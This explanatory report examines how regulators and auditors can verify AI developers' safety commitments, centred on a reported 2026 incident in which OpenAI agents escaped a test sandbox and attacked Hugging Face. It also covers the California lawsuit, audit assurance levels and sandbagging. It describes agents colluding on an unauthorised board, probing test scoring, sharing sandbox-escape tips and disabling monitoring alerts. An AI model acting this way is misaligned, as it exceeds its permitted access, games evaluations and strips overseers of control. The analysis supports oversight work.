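The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, tested a different part of OpenAI's plans. Developers often test dangerous abilities in a **sandbox**, a computing environment designed to keep a model away from outside systems. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told the public it monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes strong enough to prevent real damage.

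In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cyber abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model in what City & State PA (2026) describes as an isolated environment. California objects that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards during experiments. An ordinary reason to do this is that a company cannot measure how well a model can hack if the model refuses to try. But without the safeguards, the company depends much more on the sandbox and on the people or systems watching it.

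The models were running as agents, programs that use a model to carry out a task over many steps. They got out of the sandbox, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. OpenAI said the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A letter from state attorneys general, published by the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office (2026), cites Hugging Face's count of more than 17,000 "attacker actions".

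Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI publicly identified its own models as the attackers on 21 July. According to the California Attorney General's Office, OpenAI maintains that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

### What the investigations found

METR published a brief independent investigation on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. The isolation had therefore failed both to keep the agents off the internet and to keep them apart.

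METR's findings also corrected an early explanation of the agents' purpose. The attorneys general had written on 4 August that the agents wanted to steal an answer key and cheat on the test. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scoring worked. The difference matters for preventing another attack, because hiding the answers more carefully would not be enough if agents also look for information about the scoring.

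OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that capable agents can now work around technical controls and cooperate through unapproved channels. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI also admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

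A conduct check could easily have missed this problem. If a regulator had asked only whether OpenAI tested its models for cyber ability before release, the answer would have been yes, but the attack happened during such a test. To find the problem, the regulator would have had to ask whether anyone was watching the agents, what would trigger an alert and how quickly staff could shut the agents down.

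OpenAI's admission is good evidence that its monitoring was poor, but not enough to prove that it broke a public promise. A court or regulator can establish that only by comparing the monitoring with the exact words OpenAI used beforehand.

Any forecast that the sandbox would contain these models was wrong, but whether OpenAI should have expected the escape is a separate question. California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had left the test environment and were misusing other people's systems. Such signs can look much more obvious afterwards than they did among thousands of routine alerts. Dated warnings from OpenAI's staff, or earlier escapes that somebody had investigated, would be better evidence than a reconstruction written after the attack.

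NPR reports that OpenAI and outside researchers have since discovered further cases of agents using websites and communicating online in ways the company did not intend. In one case, described by Capital, thousands of OpenAI's agents used an old German wiki forum to share answers and advice on getting around their sandboxes. They posted about 18,000 messages in roughly six weeks. The messages were online throughout that time, but researchers did not reveal them until early September.

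California's definition of a critical safety incident may not cover even the attack on Hugging Face, because nobody has reported a death or injury. According to Associated Press, OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This later discovery comes closer to meeting the part of the definition about deceiving the developer, but a regulator would still need to know whether the agents used deception and whether their behaviour showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If a regulator receives reports only of incidents that meet the legal definition, it may miss failures that could help it anticipate a worse one.

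### What OpenAI changed

On 18 November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that the attack had shown why it should not rely on sandboxing alone. It said it had restructured its research systems to cut whole clusters of computers off from the internet, and that it now has its strongest models try to break out so it can find weaknesses. It also monitors frontier models in most settings, including all internal use where a model has access to software tools.

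Some of these statements would be easy to check. An inspector could examine network records to see whether a training cluster had a live internet connection, or choose several internal uses of tools and ask for their monitoring logs. Other statements are more open to interpretation, such as the statement that decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group.

The changes also give regulators a new forecast to test. If models keep escaping despite several layers of protection, the problem is larger than one badly designed sandbox. A lack of reported escapes would be encouraging only if OpenAI's monitoring is now good enough to detect them. OpenAI's attempts to break its own defences could help test the monitoring, because staff would know about each attempt in advance and could count how many the monitors detected.

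### California's subpoena and lawsuit

Fifteen states wrote to OpenAI in August to demand answers. California announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The Attorney General's Office said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law.

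On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court. In his office's announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), he alleged that OpenAI had misled and endangered the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

California is suing under its Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. The complaint's first page does not cite SB 53, and CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* lists only the two general claims.

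- **Unfair competition** covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that this claim concerns misleading statements about safety and agents' access to other organisations' systems without permission.
- **Public nuisance** covers harm to a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the possible harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

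SB 53 could still apply indirectly in the case, because a state can argue that a business practice is "unlawful" if it breaks another statute. California alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, which resembles a breach of SB 53's duty to comply with a safety framework. But it makes that allegation as part of its argument that OpenAI's public assurances were misleading. The lawsuit therefore does not directly test whether the state can enforce a framework under SB 53, nor does it resolve either of the Midas Project's complaints.

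The older laws may suit the case better because they let the state ask a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works without showing that the attack met SB 53's definition of an incident. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reports that the state wants to force the company to use monitoring systems and secure testing environments. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits it made through the alleged misconduct.

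The civil penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. As an illustration, 80 violations by each of the two named defendants would total $400,000, though a court might count violations differently, for example by treating each misleading statement as one. An order to change its testing could cost a company of OpenAI's size far more.

### The 80 losses of control

In its complaint, California says OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to NPR, the state claims this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found.

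Bonta has described the attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 known incidents. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* quotes his office's phrase "at least 80 cyber incidents". IBTimes UK notes that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Without that context, the figure could suggest that OpenAI's agents had attacked 80 organisations.

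The public does not know what OpenAI counted as losing control. The cases could range from an agent breaking into a government database to one reaching a website that the test was supposed to block and doing nothing there. Some may have involved one agent and others hundreds. The figure shows that the attack was not an isolated failure of control, but the public will know little about how serious the other cases were until OpenAI or the state publishes a list.

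OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company had not identified another incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). The state points to a June incident in which an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for health statistics. The two accounts could both be accurate, since the June incident could be serious but less severe. To judge its severity, a regulator would need to know what data the agent reached and what it did with that data.

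The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has cooperated. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). It accuses the company of withholding details of all the incidents it knows about. Pusateri denied stonewalling and told Myrow that OpenAI had briefed the office several times. The number of briefings won't settle the dispute, because OpenAI could have given them without handing over the logs. The state could support its accusation by showing which documents it asked for and which it received.

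Pusateri also said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has found. This claim has some support, since NPR notes that Anthropic and Meta have both reported that their systems hacked into places they should not have. If several companies have the same problem, OpenAI's internal culture may matter less than California claims. But other companies' problems do not answer the allegation that OpenAI described its safeguards inaccurately, which depends on what OpenAI said and did.

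The lawsuit could produce evidence that the public filings do not contain. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a judge might order better monitoring. He also said that discovery, when each side must hand over relevant evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. Myrow cautions that a settlement before trial could keep much of this from becoming public. IBTimes UK reports that no court has ruled on the allegations.

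This is a slow way to learn about a safety failure. The attack was in July, the subpoena followed in September, and the state was still asking for details when the lawsuit came in November. During that time, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. A regulator that can get test logs only through a lawsuit will usually be investigating a model the company has already replaced.

### Why the cases cannot give a compliance rate

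People discovered these problems in different ways, and each method is better at finding some kinds of failure than others.

| Case | How it came to light | What would help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| **20% compute pledge** | Departing staff and anonymous sources | Total compute secured by July 2023 and chip time by project |
| **GPT-5.3-Codex** | A watchdog's reading of published documents | Notes from before the tests showing how staff understood the rule |
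| **Missing risk tiers** | A watchdog's reading of published documents | Dated tier decisions for the three models |
| **Hugging Face attack** | The victim | Agent logs, monitoring alerts and earlier warnings from staff |

The known cases leave out an unknown number of failures. A watchdog that relies on public documents cannot notice a skipped test if the company publishes nothing about it, and a victim can report an attack only after detecting it. If an agent escapes and does no visible damage, or a team quietly drops an internal review, perhaps nobody outside the company knows.

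These disputes also leave out the promises that companies kept. Reporters rarely write about a developer that ran every test on schedule. Nobody has counted how many commitments OpenAI met during the same period, so the four disputes might represent a large or very small share of its commitments.

OpenAI has published two detailed frameworks and long system cards, which give critics more to compare with its actions. It is also one of the most closely watched AI companies. These cases therefore do not show that it is less reliable than its competitors.

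The count of 80 losses of control has the same limitation, because OpenAI has not said how many tests it ran. The failure rate would be 0.8% if it ran 10,000 tests and 0.0008% if it ran ten million. The count could also rise as monitoring improves, even if the agents are behaving better. OpenAI says it has created a framework for identifying misaligned activity since July, so a difference between this year's count and next year's may partly reflect changes in how closely the company monitors its agents.

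A single case can still disprove a general claim, even if such cases are rare. After the July incident, no developer can reasonably tell a regulator that sandboxed agents cannot attack outside systems. The Codex dispute also shows that one unclear condition can leave a company and its critics arguing over whether a safeguard was required.

To estimate how often a developer keeps its commitments, a regulator would have to choose which ones to check before knowing how they turned out. It might pick 40 at random from a framework and ask for the records on each. If the records showed that the developer had kept 30 and broken four, but there were no usable records for the other six, the regulator would know that the developer had kept between 75% and 90% of the sample. It would also know where the developer's records were too poor to support a conclusion.

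## Independent tests and audits

To check 40 of a developer's commitments, a regulator needs someone who can go into the company and examine its records. Several governments now want independent auditors to do this and establish what the company did. Outside experts can also test the model itself to find out what it can do and how well its developer understands it.

### Scoring a developer's predictions

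Forecasts of test results are easier to score than forecasts of severe harm, because the regulator can run the tests and compare the results with the forecasts. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, Chan proposes scoring developers on such forecasts, a method Chan calls **prediction evaluation**. In Chan's example, a regulator is deciding whether to approve a model for release.

1. The developer submits the model and the results of its own tests.
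2. The regulator builds new tests of the same kind of task, with more varied inputs.
3. The developer's staff work in a monitored setting where they cannot run the new tests.
4. The regulator describes each test, and the staff predict whether the model will pass it.
5. The regulator compares the predictions with the results.

A developer that gets about half its yes-or-no predictions right has done no better than chance. The regulator could then ask for more tests, require closer monitoring after release, or block the release until the developer predicts better.

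Yes-or-no answers hide how confident the developer was. A regulator could ask for probabilities instead and calculate a **Brier score**, the average squared gap between each probability and the outcome:

**Brier score = average of (p − o)²**

- **p** is the probability the developer gave that the model would pass.
- **o** is 1 if the model passed and 0 if it failed.

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25. Suppose Larkfield predicts the results of four tests of its model's hacking ability.

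| Test | Larkfield's probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a known flaw in a web server | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Write a program that exploits the flaw | 0.7 | 1 | 0.09 |
| Spread from one computer to the rest of a network | 0.2 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Break into a fully updated network | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 |

Larkfield's average Brier score is about 0.19, only a little better than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time. Marking each answer right or wrong would have given it three out of four, but would not have shown that it was confident in its wrong answer on the third test, which was for a dangerous ability. If it had answered 50% on that test, its average would have been 0.09.

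Four tests are too few to prove much. Someone guessing at random would get at least three out of four right 31% of the time. With 40 unrelated tests, a guesser would have about a 0.1% chance of getting 30 or more right.

Some tests are also easier to predict than others, so Chan suggests comparing the developer's predictions with those of a control group of outsiders who know only basic facts, such as the model's size and training compute. If the outsiders scored 0.15 on Larkfield's tests, the company's detailed knowledge of its model would not have helped it predict the results.

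A developer that underestimates what its model can do may release something dangerous, so a regulator might penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates. But then the developer could protect itself by predicting that the model would pass every test. Chan suggests judging the developer's reasoning as well as its answers, or penalising developers that consistently overestimate.

Chan is unsure whether the method is worth the effort. A regulator could run the extra tests without asking for predictions and act on the results. It may also be that nobody predicts test results well, in which case the scores would not separate careful developers from careless ones.

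One reason to try scoring developers' predictions of their models' test results is that no regulator can test every situation in which a model will be used, so it has to rely partly on the developer's judgement. Larkfield's claim about untrained hackers depended on that judgement. A poor score would have been a reason to doubt the claim, but a good score would have supported it only weakly, because predicting a model's test results is different from predicting what two teenagers will do with it.

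### What outside testers add

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* argues that independent tests can give a fuller picture of a model's abilities and safeguards than the developer may get alone. For example, the institute, a government body that tests advanced models, can show a developer a specific attack that gets past a model's safeguards so that the developer can strengthen them.

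*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found safety problems in models before release, and that the developers fixed them. These examples show that outside testers can find problems in time for a developer to act, but not how many problems they miss. A regulator would learn more from dated findings and the developer's replies, which would show whether the company already knew about each problem.

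*The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) notes that CAISI works through voluntary agreements with developers. A weakness of relying on such agreements for access is that a regulator may have the least evidence about the least cooperative companies.

Tests are also better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. A model that breaks into a test network clearly has the ability to do so, but one that fails may lack the ability or may not have been given the right instructions or tools. After OpenAI released GPT-3, for instance, people discovered that it did much better on many tasks when prompted to reason step by step, so earlier testers could have underestimated it in good faith.

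### Why a test may not match real use

A developer may release a model with different settings from those the testers examined. Brundage and colleagues point out that a company can change the risk without retraining the model, for example by relaxing a filter or giving the model access to a new tool. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024) warns that test results do not guarantee that a model will behave the same way in real conditions, or predict what will happen if someone modifies it.

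Safeguards often cause confusion about test results. Testing a model without them shows what it could do if they failed or if a thief ran a stolen copy, while testing it with them shows what ordinary users can get from it. If Larkfield reported a low hacking score with its filters on, and an outside firm reported a high score with them off, both scores could be right. A regulator therefore needs the test settings as well as the scores.

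Problems can appear even after extensive testing. Chan cites the example of GPT-4, whose safeguards users got around shortly after its release. Testers may have only a few weeks with a model, while users can keep looking for ways around its safeguards for as long as it is available.

A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. If it deliberately does badly, which researchers call **sandbagging**, a tester who sees only its answers may mistake this for a lack of ability. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors investigate by examining the model's internal workings. They would also have auditors develop a statistical "signature" of the tested model and check it against the model in public use. This would help a regulator find out whether the outside firm in Larkfield's report tested the June model or an earlier version.

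### What an auditor examines

An auditor would look inside Larkfield for evidence of whether it ran its promised tests on time and who decided to release the model, because the model's test scores cannot show either.

An auditor checking the promise to test every model before release, for example, would compare the dates in the test logs with the date of the release decision and check which version of the framework was in force. The auditor would also rerun some of the tests and hold separate interviews with the engineer who ran them and the manager who approved the release. The auditor has to choose which commitments to check, because if Larkfield chose, it could offer only its best-documented decisions.

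This would be a compliance audit, and Larkfield would pass. An auditor assessing whether the plan was adequate would also ask whether Larkfield had chosen the right tests. Larkfield tested the model's own hacking skill, but it had predicted what beginners could do with the model's help. An auditor could have pointed out this gap before the hospital break-in.

California lawmakers have considered separate standards for the two kinds of audit. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a June 2026 draft by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a "minimum compliance standard" for meeting state law and an "advanced safety standard" for going substantially beyond it. The advanced standard would cover whether a company's safeguards were adequate and the remaining risk appropriate. Auditors are more likely to disagree about adequacy than about compliance, because they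 have to judge how much risk is acceptable as well as establish what the company did.

An audit can also be accurate about one product but misleading about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an **abstraction error**. If an auditor examined only Larkfield's June model, a favourable report would not cover the second model its engineers were using. A company might also protect its public product well but store the model's weights on a poorly secured computer. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend auditing the whole company, including its models, its chips and how it makes decisions.

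### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) to indicate how much confidence readers should place in an audit. At higher levels, auditors need more time and access, and they take less on trust.

| Level | Length and estimated cost | Access | What the auditor can find | What the auditor may miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1: limited** | A few weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of the model, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, obvious gaps in documents | Differences between documents and practice, undisclosed models |
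| **AAL-2: moderate** | Several months, $1 million or more | Deeper access to important models, samples of logs, compute and decision records, staff from several departments | Careless practice, selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the sample, undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| **AAL-3: high** | Several years, several million dollars a year | All models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment, large undisclosed runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion between several parties |
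| **AAL-4: very high** | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records across the company's computers, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new ways of evading checks |

At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they have checked directly, for example by repeating some of the company's tests. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

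An AAL-2 audit could support most of a conduct check on Larkfield, but it might not reveal the second model. The regulator would need AAL-3 for that, which was not yet feasible when the paper came out in January 2026. According to the paper, AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 if significant investment began soon. Until then, a regulator should not treat a favourable audit as evidence that a company has declared every model, and would still need cloud bills, chip records and whistleblowers.

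The four levels are a proposal, and only AAL-1 had been through early pilots when the paper appeared. The paper describes its cost estimates as very uncertain. Many of its authors also work for organisations that test or audit AI, which could benefit if audits became compulsory. But the paper states clearly what each level would miss, and a regulator can use that information even if it adopts a different scale.

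Audits also go out of date. An audit report on Larkfield signed in April would not have covered the May change to the danger threshold or the June release. Brundage and colleagues propose reviewing slow-changing matters, such as governance, every six or twelve months and adding reviews after releases and incidents. They would use automated monitoring for settings that can change from day to day.

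### The audit schemes so far

Of the three states with frontier AI laws, only Illinois has made audits compulsory. California regulates auditors but doesn't require developers to hire one. At the national level, developers have made voluntary promises.

| Scheme | Does a developer need an audit? | What the outsiders examine | If there is no audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Illinois SB 315** | Yes, every year from 2028, for large developers | Substantial compliance with the law, and internal controls | Penalty of up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
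| **California SB 813 and AB 1405** | No | Compliance with state law, or AI risks more broadly | No penalty |
| **Embedded evaluators** | Promised by Anthropic and OpenAI | The company's models and safety work, from inside | No specific penalty |
| **White House accord** | Promised by six companies | Whether controls and monitoring work as intended | No penalty |

In Illinois, the auditor must have proven expertise in the safety of frontier models and no financial conflict of interest. According to the National Law Review, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the audit, and send both to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General. A company that becomes a large developer after the start date has 90 days to hire an auditor.

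The law requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so an audit of compliance with the law should also check whether they did. But a company could be in "substantial" compliance and pass despite some breaches. A regulator would learn more from a list of the breaches than from the overall verdict. The duty to have a framework starts in 2028, so the first audit to cover a full year of that duty is unlikely before 2029.

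California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on auditing on 9 September 2026. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that AB 1405 will prohibit unregistered auditors from auditing the controls a company needs to comply with state law, starting in January 2029. Auditors may not review their own earlier work, and they must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. They must report whether the company followed its internal safety standards and describe the limits of the audit. Both details would help a regulator check the company's conduct.

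SB 813 adds a voluntary tier of "independent verification organisations", which must show the state their expertise in assessing AI risks. If someone sues a company over harm from its model, an audit of the company under this law is relevant but does not decide the case. Mondaq suggests that courts might treat the audit as a point in the company's favour. That gives companies some reason to commission an audit, but it could also encourage them to choose an undemanding one. A court would have to look at how thorough the audit was before giving it much weight.

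**Embedded evaluators.** After AI agents attacked several organisations this year, the heads of leading AI companies committed to independent evaluations, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to embed outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

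Embedded evaluators could follow work between releases, when a visiting auditor would be absent. At Larkfield, they might have noticed engineers using an unfamiliar model in the spring. How much they notice will depend on which meetings they can attend and which systems they can access. But they may become friendly with the people whose work they are judging, or start to see problems from the company's point of view.

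A legislative proposal that Anthropic published in June describes in more detail what evaluators might do. They would read a company's unredacted risk report, use its most capable models and question its staff. They would then publish a review saying whether they agreed with the report's main claims and whether the redactions were justified. Their view on the redactions would be especially useful because the public can't judge a redaction without seeing the removed text.

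**The White House accord.** President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement on 29 September. As the National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* describes it, each company should have four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and use;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an outside auditor or evaluator that checks them independently;
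- an independent committee of the board that oversees both sets of reports.

Under the third layer, the auditor has to establish whether the monitoring works in practice, which addresses the weakness that OpenAI's agents exposed in July. But the accord is voluntary, sets no technical standards for the audits, and assigns no federal agency to supervise them. A board could receive a critical report and do nothing, and the regulator might never learn of it.

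### Two reports from November 2026

Newsom wanted stronger rules soon after signing the two auditing laws. In an executive order on 18 September, he asked for advice on placing verification organisations inside AI companies to verify the companies' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. According to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026), he also asked for advice on adding losses of control, such as the Hugging Face attack, to the state's definition of a critical safety incident.

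On 10 November, before the state published its answer, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace released *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Singer, Bateman and colleagues. The report defends the approach behind SB 53, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while the government verifies their claims. It argues that policymakers who act too early may entrench rules that do not work, but that waiting may leave the public exposed to serious risks. The law is meant to produce evidence that will help policymakers make better rules later.

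Singer and colleagues consider SB 53 only a first step. They say California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also note that the state still has to decide some details of how to apply the law, including how detailed safety frameworks should be.

California's *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* followed on 18 November. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote it after consulting four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists the document's main proposals. The state would set minimum standards for AI companies, and independent organisations would test and verify models throughout training, development and use. The state could also order a company to shut down a model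 in an emergency.

CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* gives further proposals that would make developers' plans easier to check:

- The state would license auditors, and could revoke the licence of any that lacked independence or expertise.
- State officials might assign auditors to companies, instead of letting companies choose.
- Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days.
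- Contractors and former employees would gain whistleblower protection.
- Developers would disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development.

Under the last proposal, frontier developers would have to report compute use to California for the first time. The reports would cover only compute used to automate AI development, but checking them would require records of how much chip time each project used. Outsiders lack the same kind of records in the dispute over OpenAI's 20% pledge. The state would also have to define "automating AI development", since many engineers use AI to write ordinary code.

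Singer and colleagues emphasise gathering evidence before adding rules, while the state's report recommends compulsory standards now. Compulsory testing fits both approaches, because the tests would produce evidence as well as enforce rules. Fixed safety standards are riskier if the science is still changing, so the state would need to revise them often. None of the state's proposals is law yet, and legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December.

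### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The most common objection to audits is that the company being audited hires the auditor. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator who wrote AB 1405, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators worry about whether companies will give them access again. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. His testimony is stronger evidence than a critic's suspicion because METR is one of the organisations under this pressure.

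Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares the problem to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies selling bonds could shop around for the rating they wanted. She suggests that companies and governments pay into a common fund for evaluators, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. The fund would weaken the link between a favourable report and the evaluator's next payment. But a company that could still choose its evaluator could avoid the strict ones. Having the state assign the evaluator would solve that problem, provided officials knew enough to choose well.

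More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September calling for other protections. They want evaluators to have full control over what they publish, and they want companies to give several evaluation groups the same access as their own safety staff. Editorial control matters especially because no company promised it in any of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored. Having several groups would also make it harder for a company to hide a bad result by dropping one evaluator.

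California's report includes a surcharge on the fees that companies pay auditors, which would help fund CalCompute, a public computing service. If the surcharge were a percentage of the fee, it could discourage thorough audits, which cost more and would therefore incur a larger surcharge. A flat charge on every large developer would raise money without this effect.

### Too few qualified people

Hatheway writes that most researchers who can evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them, and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. An audit may also need specialists in cybersecurity, biology, mental health and corporate governance, and a small firm is unlikely to employ all of them.

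Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor hire specialist firms for different parts of an audit. California will let licensed accountants meet some of its requirements by following their existing professional rules. Accountants could check dates, approvals and records, but would need technical help to judge the quality of a hacking test.

Independence rules make the shortage worse because they can exclude former employees of AI companies, who often know the most about how such companies work. AB 1405 has a narrow rule that bars an auditor from assigning anyone who, within the past 12 months, had significant responsibility at the company for the matter under audit. That person could still audit a different company immediately.

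People also move in the other direction. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar worked on the Carnegie report before joining Anthropic, and commented on California's report for the company. Dean Ball, one of its advisers and a co-author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, is now at OpenAI. These moves show how small the field is and why Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for moves from auditing to industry as well as from industry to auditing. They do not show that either report was biased.

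### Trade secrets

An auditor who works for several competitors is more likely to leak a company's secrets. Companies in other industries already manage similar risks. Two companies discussing a merger, for instance, may let a separate team examine confidential records in a closed environment. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI auditors work at the company's offices or on monitored computers, and that different auditors see different parts of the evidence.

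Technology may eventually reduce how much an auditor needs to see. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a method that lets an evaluator test a model while protecting both the model and the test, but so far only on small systems outside normal service. For now, a regulator that wants a detailed audit has to trust people and contracts as well as software.

The tests need protection too. If a company can watch an evaluator's tests, it may train its next model to pass them. Future results would then look better even if the model was no safer.

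### Cost and box-ticking

An AAL-2 audit would cost an estimated $1 million, which any company that counts as a large developer under the state laws could afford, although staff would also have to spend time answering questions. If audits stayed voluntary, careful companies would spend this money and time while their competitors did not. Brundage and colleagues give this as a reason to seek wide participation.

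The state would also have to pay to run the auditor programme. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) gives an estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version of the bill. Assigning auditors to companies and checking the quality of the auditors' work would probably add to this.

Making audits compulsory may also change how companies treat them. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only to satisfy the law. Evaluators may then find it harder to persuade them to make deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan worries instead about companies that volunteer for tests to reassure the public without really wanting to find problems. She thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this.

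Both problems are plausible, and a regulator could reduce them by making audits less predictable. The law could require an annual audit but let the auditor choose which commitments to examine and follow up on anything suspicious. Siegel-Singh also recommends that evaluators share their results so that others can judge their work. If a second team repeated a few of the tests in each audit, an auditor who had done only a superficial check would be more likely to be caught.

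## What energy planning shows about plans and outcomes

AI regulators have at most about a year of filings to learn from, whereas American electricity regulators have received plans from utilities for decades. Researchers have compared some of those plans with what the utilities built and how much power their customers used. More recently, data centre developers have begun filing plans with utilities that are close to compute plans but are written in megawatts.

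### The integrated resource plan

In an **integrated resource plan**, a utility forecasts how much electricity its customers will need, often over the next 20 years, and says how it will meet that need. The forecast covers total energy use and peak demand, the most power customers will draw at once. The utility then compares combinations of new power plants, purchases from other companies and programmes to reduce consumption, and names the combination it prefers.

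A utility files its plan with a state regulator, usually called a public utilities commission, and consumer groups can question the assumptions. The utility files a new plan every few years. The commission generally decides on large purchases separately, when the utility applies for approval, so it can compare each purchase with the plan.

Carvallo, Larsen and colleagues (2016) note in *Load Forecasting in Electric Utility Integrated Resource Planning* that state rules generally require an open process but not a test of whether the forecasting methods work. California is an exception. About 30 states use integrated resource plans, but Carvallo and colleagues found little or no earlier research on how the plans turned out.

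### Forecast and actual demand

The researchers, most of them at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, took plans that 12 utilities in the western United States had filed between 2003 and 2007. They compared the forecasts with actual demand up to 2014. One of their measures adds up the errors for every year:

**Total error = sum of (forecast − actual) ÷ sum of actual demand**

Years that were too high and too low cancel out, so the result shows whether a utility leaned in one direction. They also compared the average yearly growth each utility expected with the growth that occurred. Six of the twelve show the range:

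| Utility | Expected growth in energy use per year | Actual growth per year | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portland General Electric | 2.6% | 0.2% | 19% |
| Avista | 1.7% | −0.1% | 17% |
| Nevada Power | 2.3% | 0.1% | 13% |
| Public Service Company of New Mexico | 2.2% | −1.4% | 7% |
| PacifiCorp | 1.9% | 1.3% | 6% |
| NorthWestern | 0.6% | 1.2% | −2% |

Eleven of the twelve utilities overestimated growth in energy use. Eight of the eleven that forecast peak demand also overestimated its growth. The utilities' ranking depends on the measure used. The New Mexico utility had the largest gap between forecast and actual growth, but its total error was moderate because the growth figures compare only the first and last years.

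The recession that began in 2008 explains much of the error. Few forecasters anywhere had predicted it, and it hit every utility in the sample, so the eleven utilities' errors are not independent. The utilities lowered their forecasts in later plans, after the recession, but still set them too high, mostly because they expected the economy to recover as quickly as it had in the past. A regulator could reasonably excuse the first error and ask harder questions about the third or fourth in the same direction.

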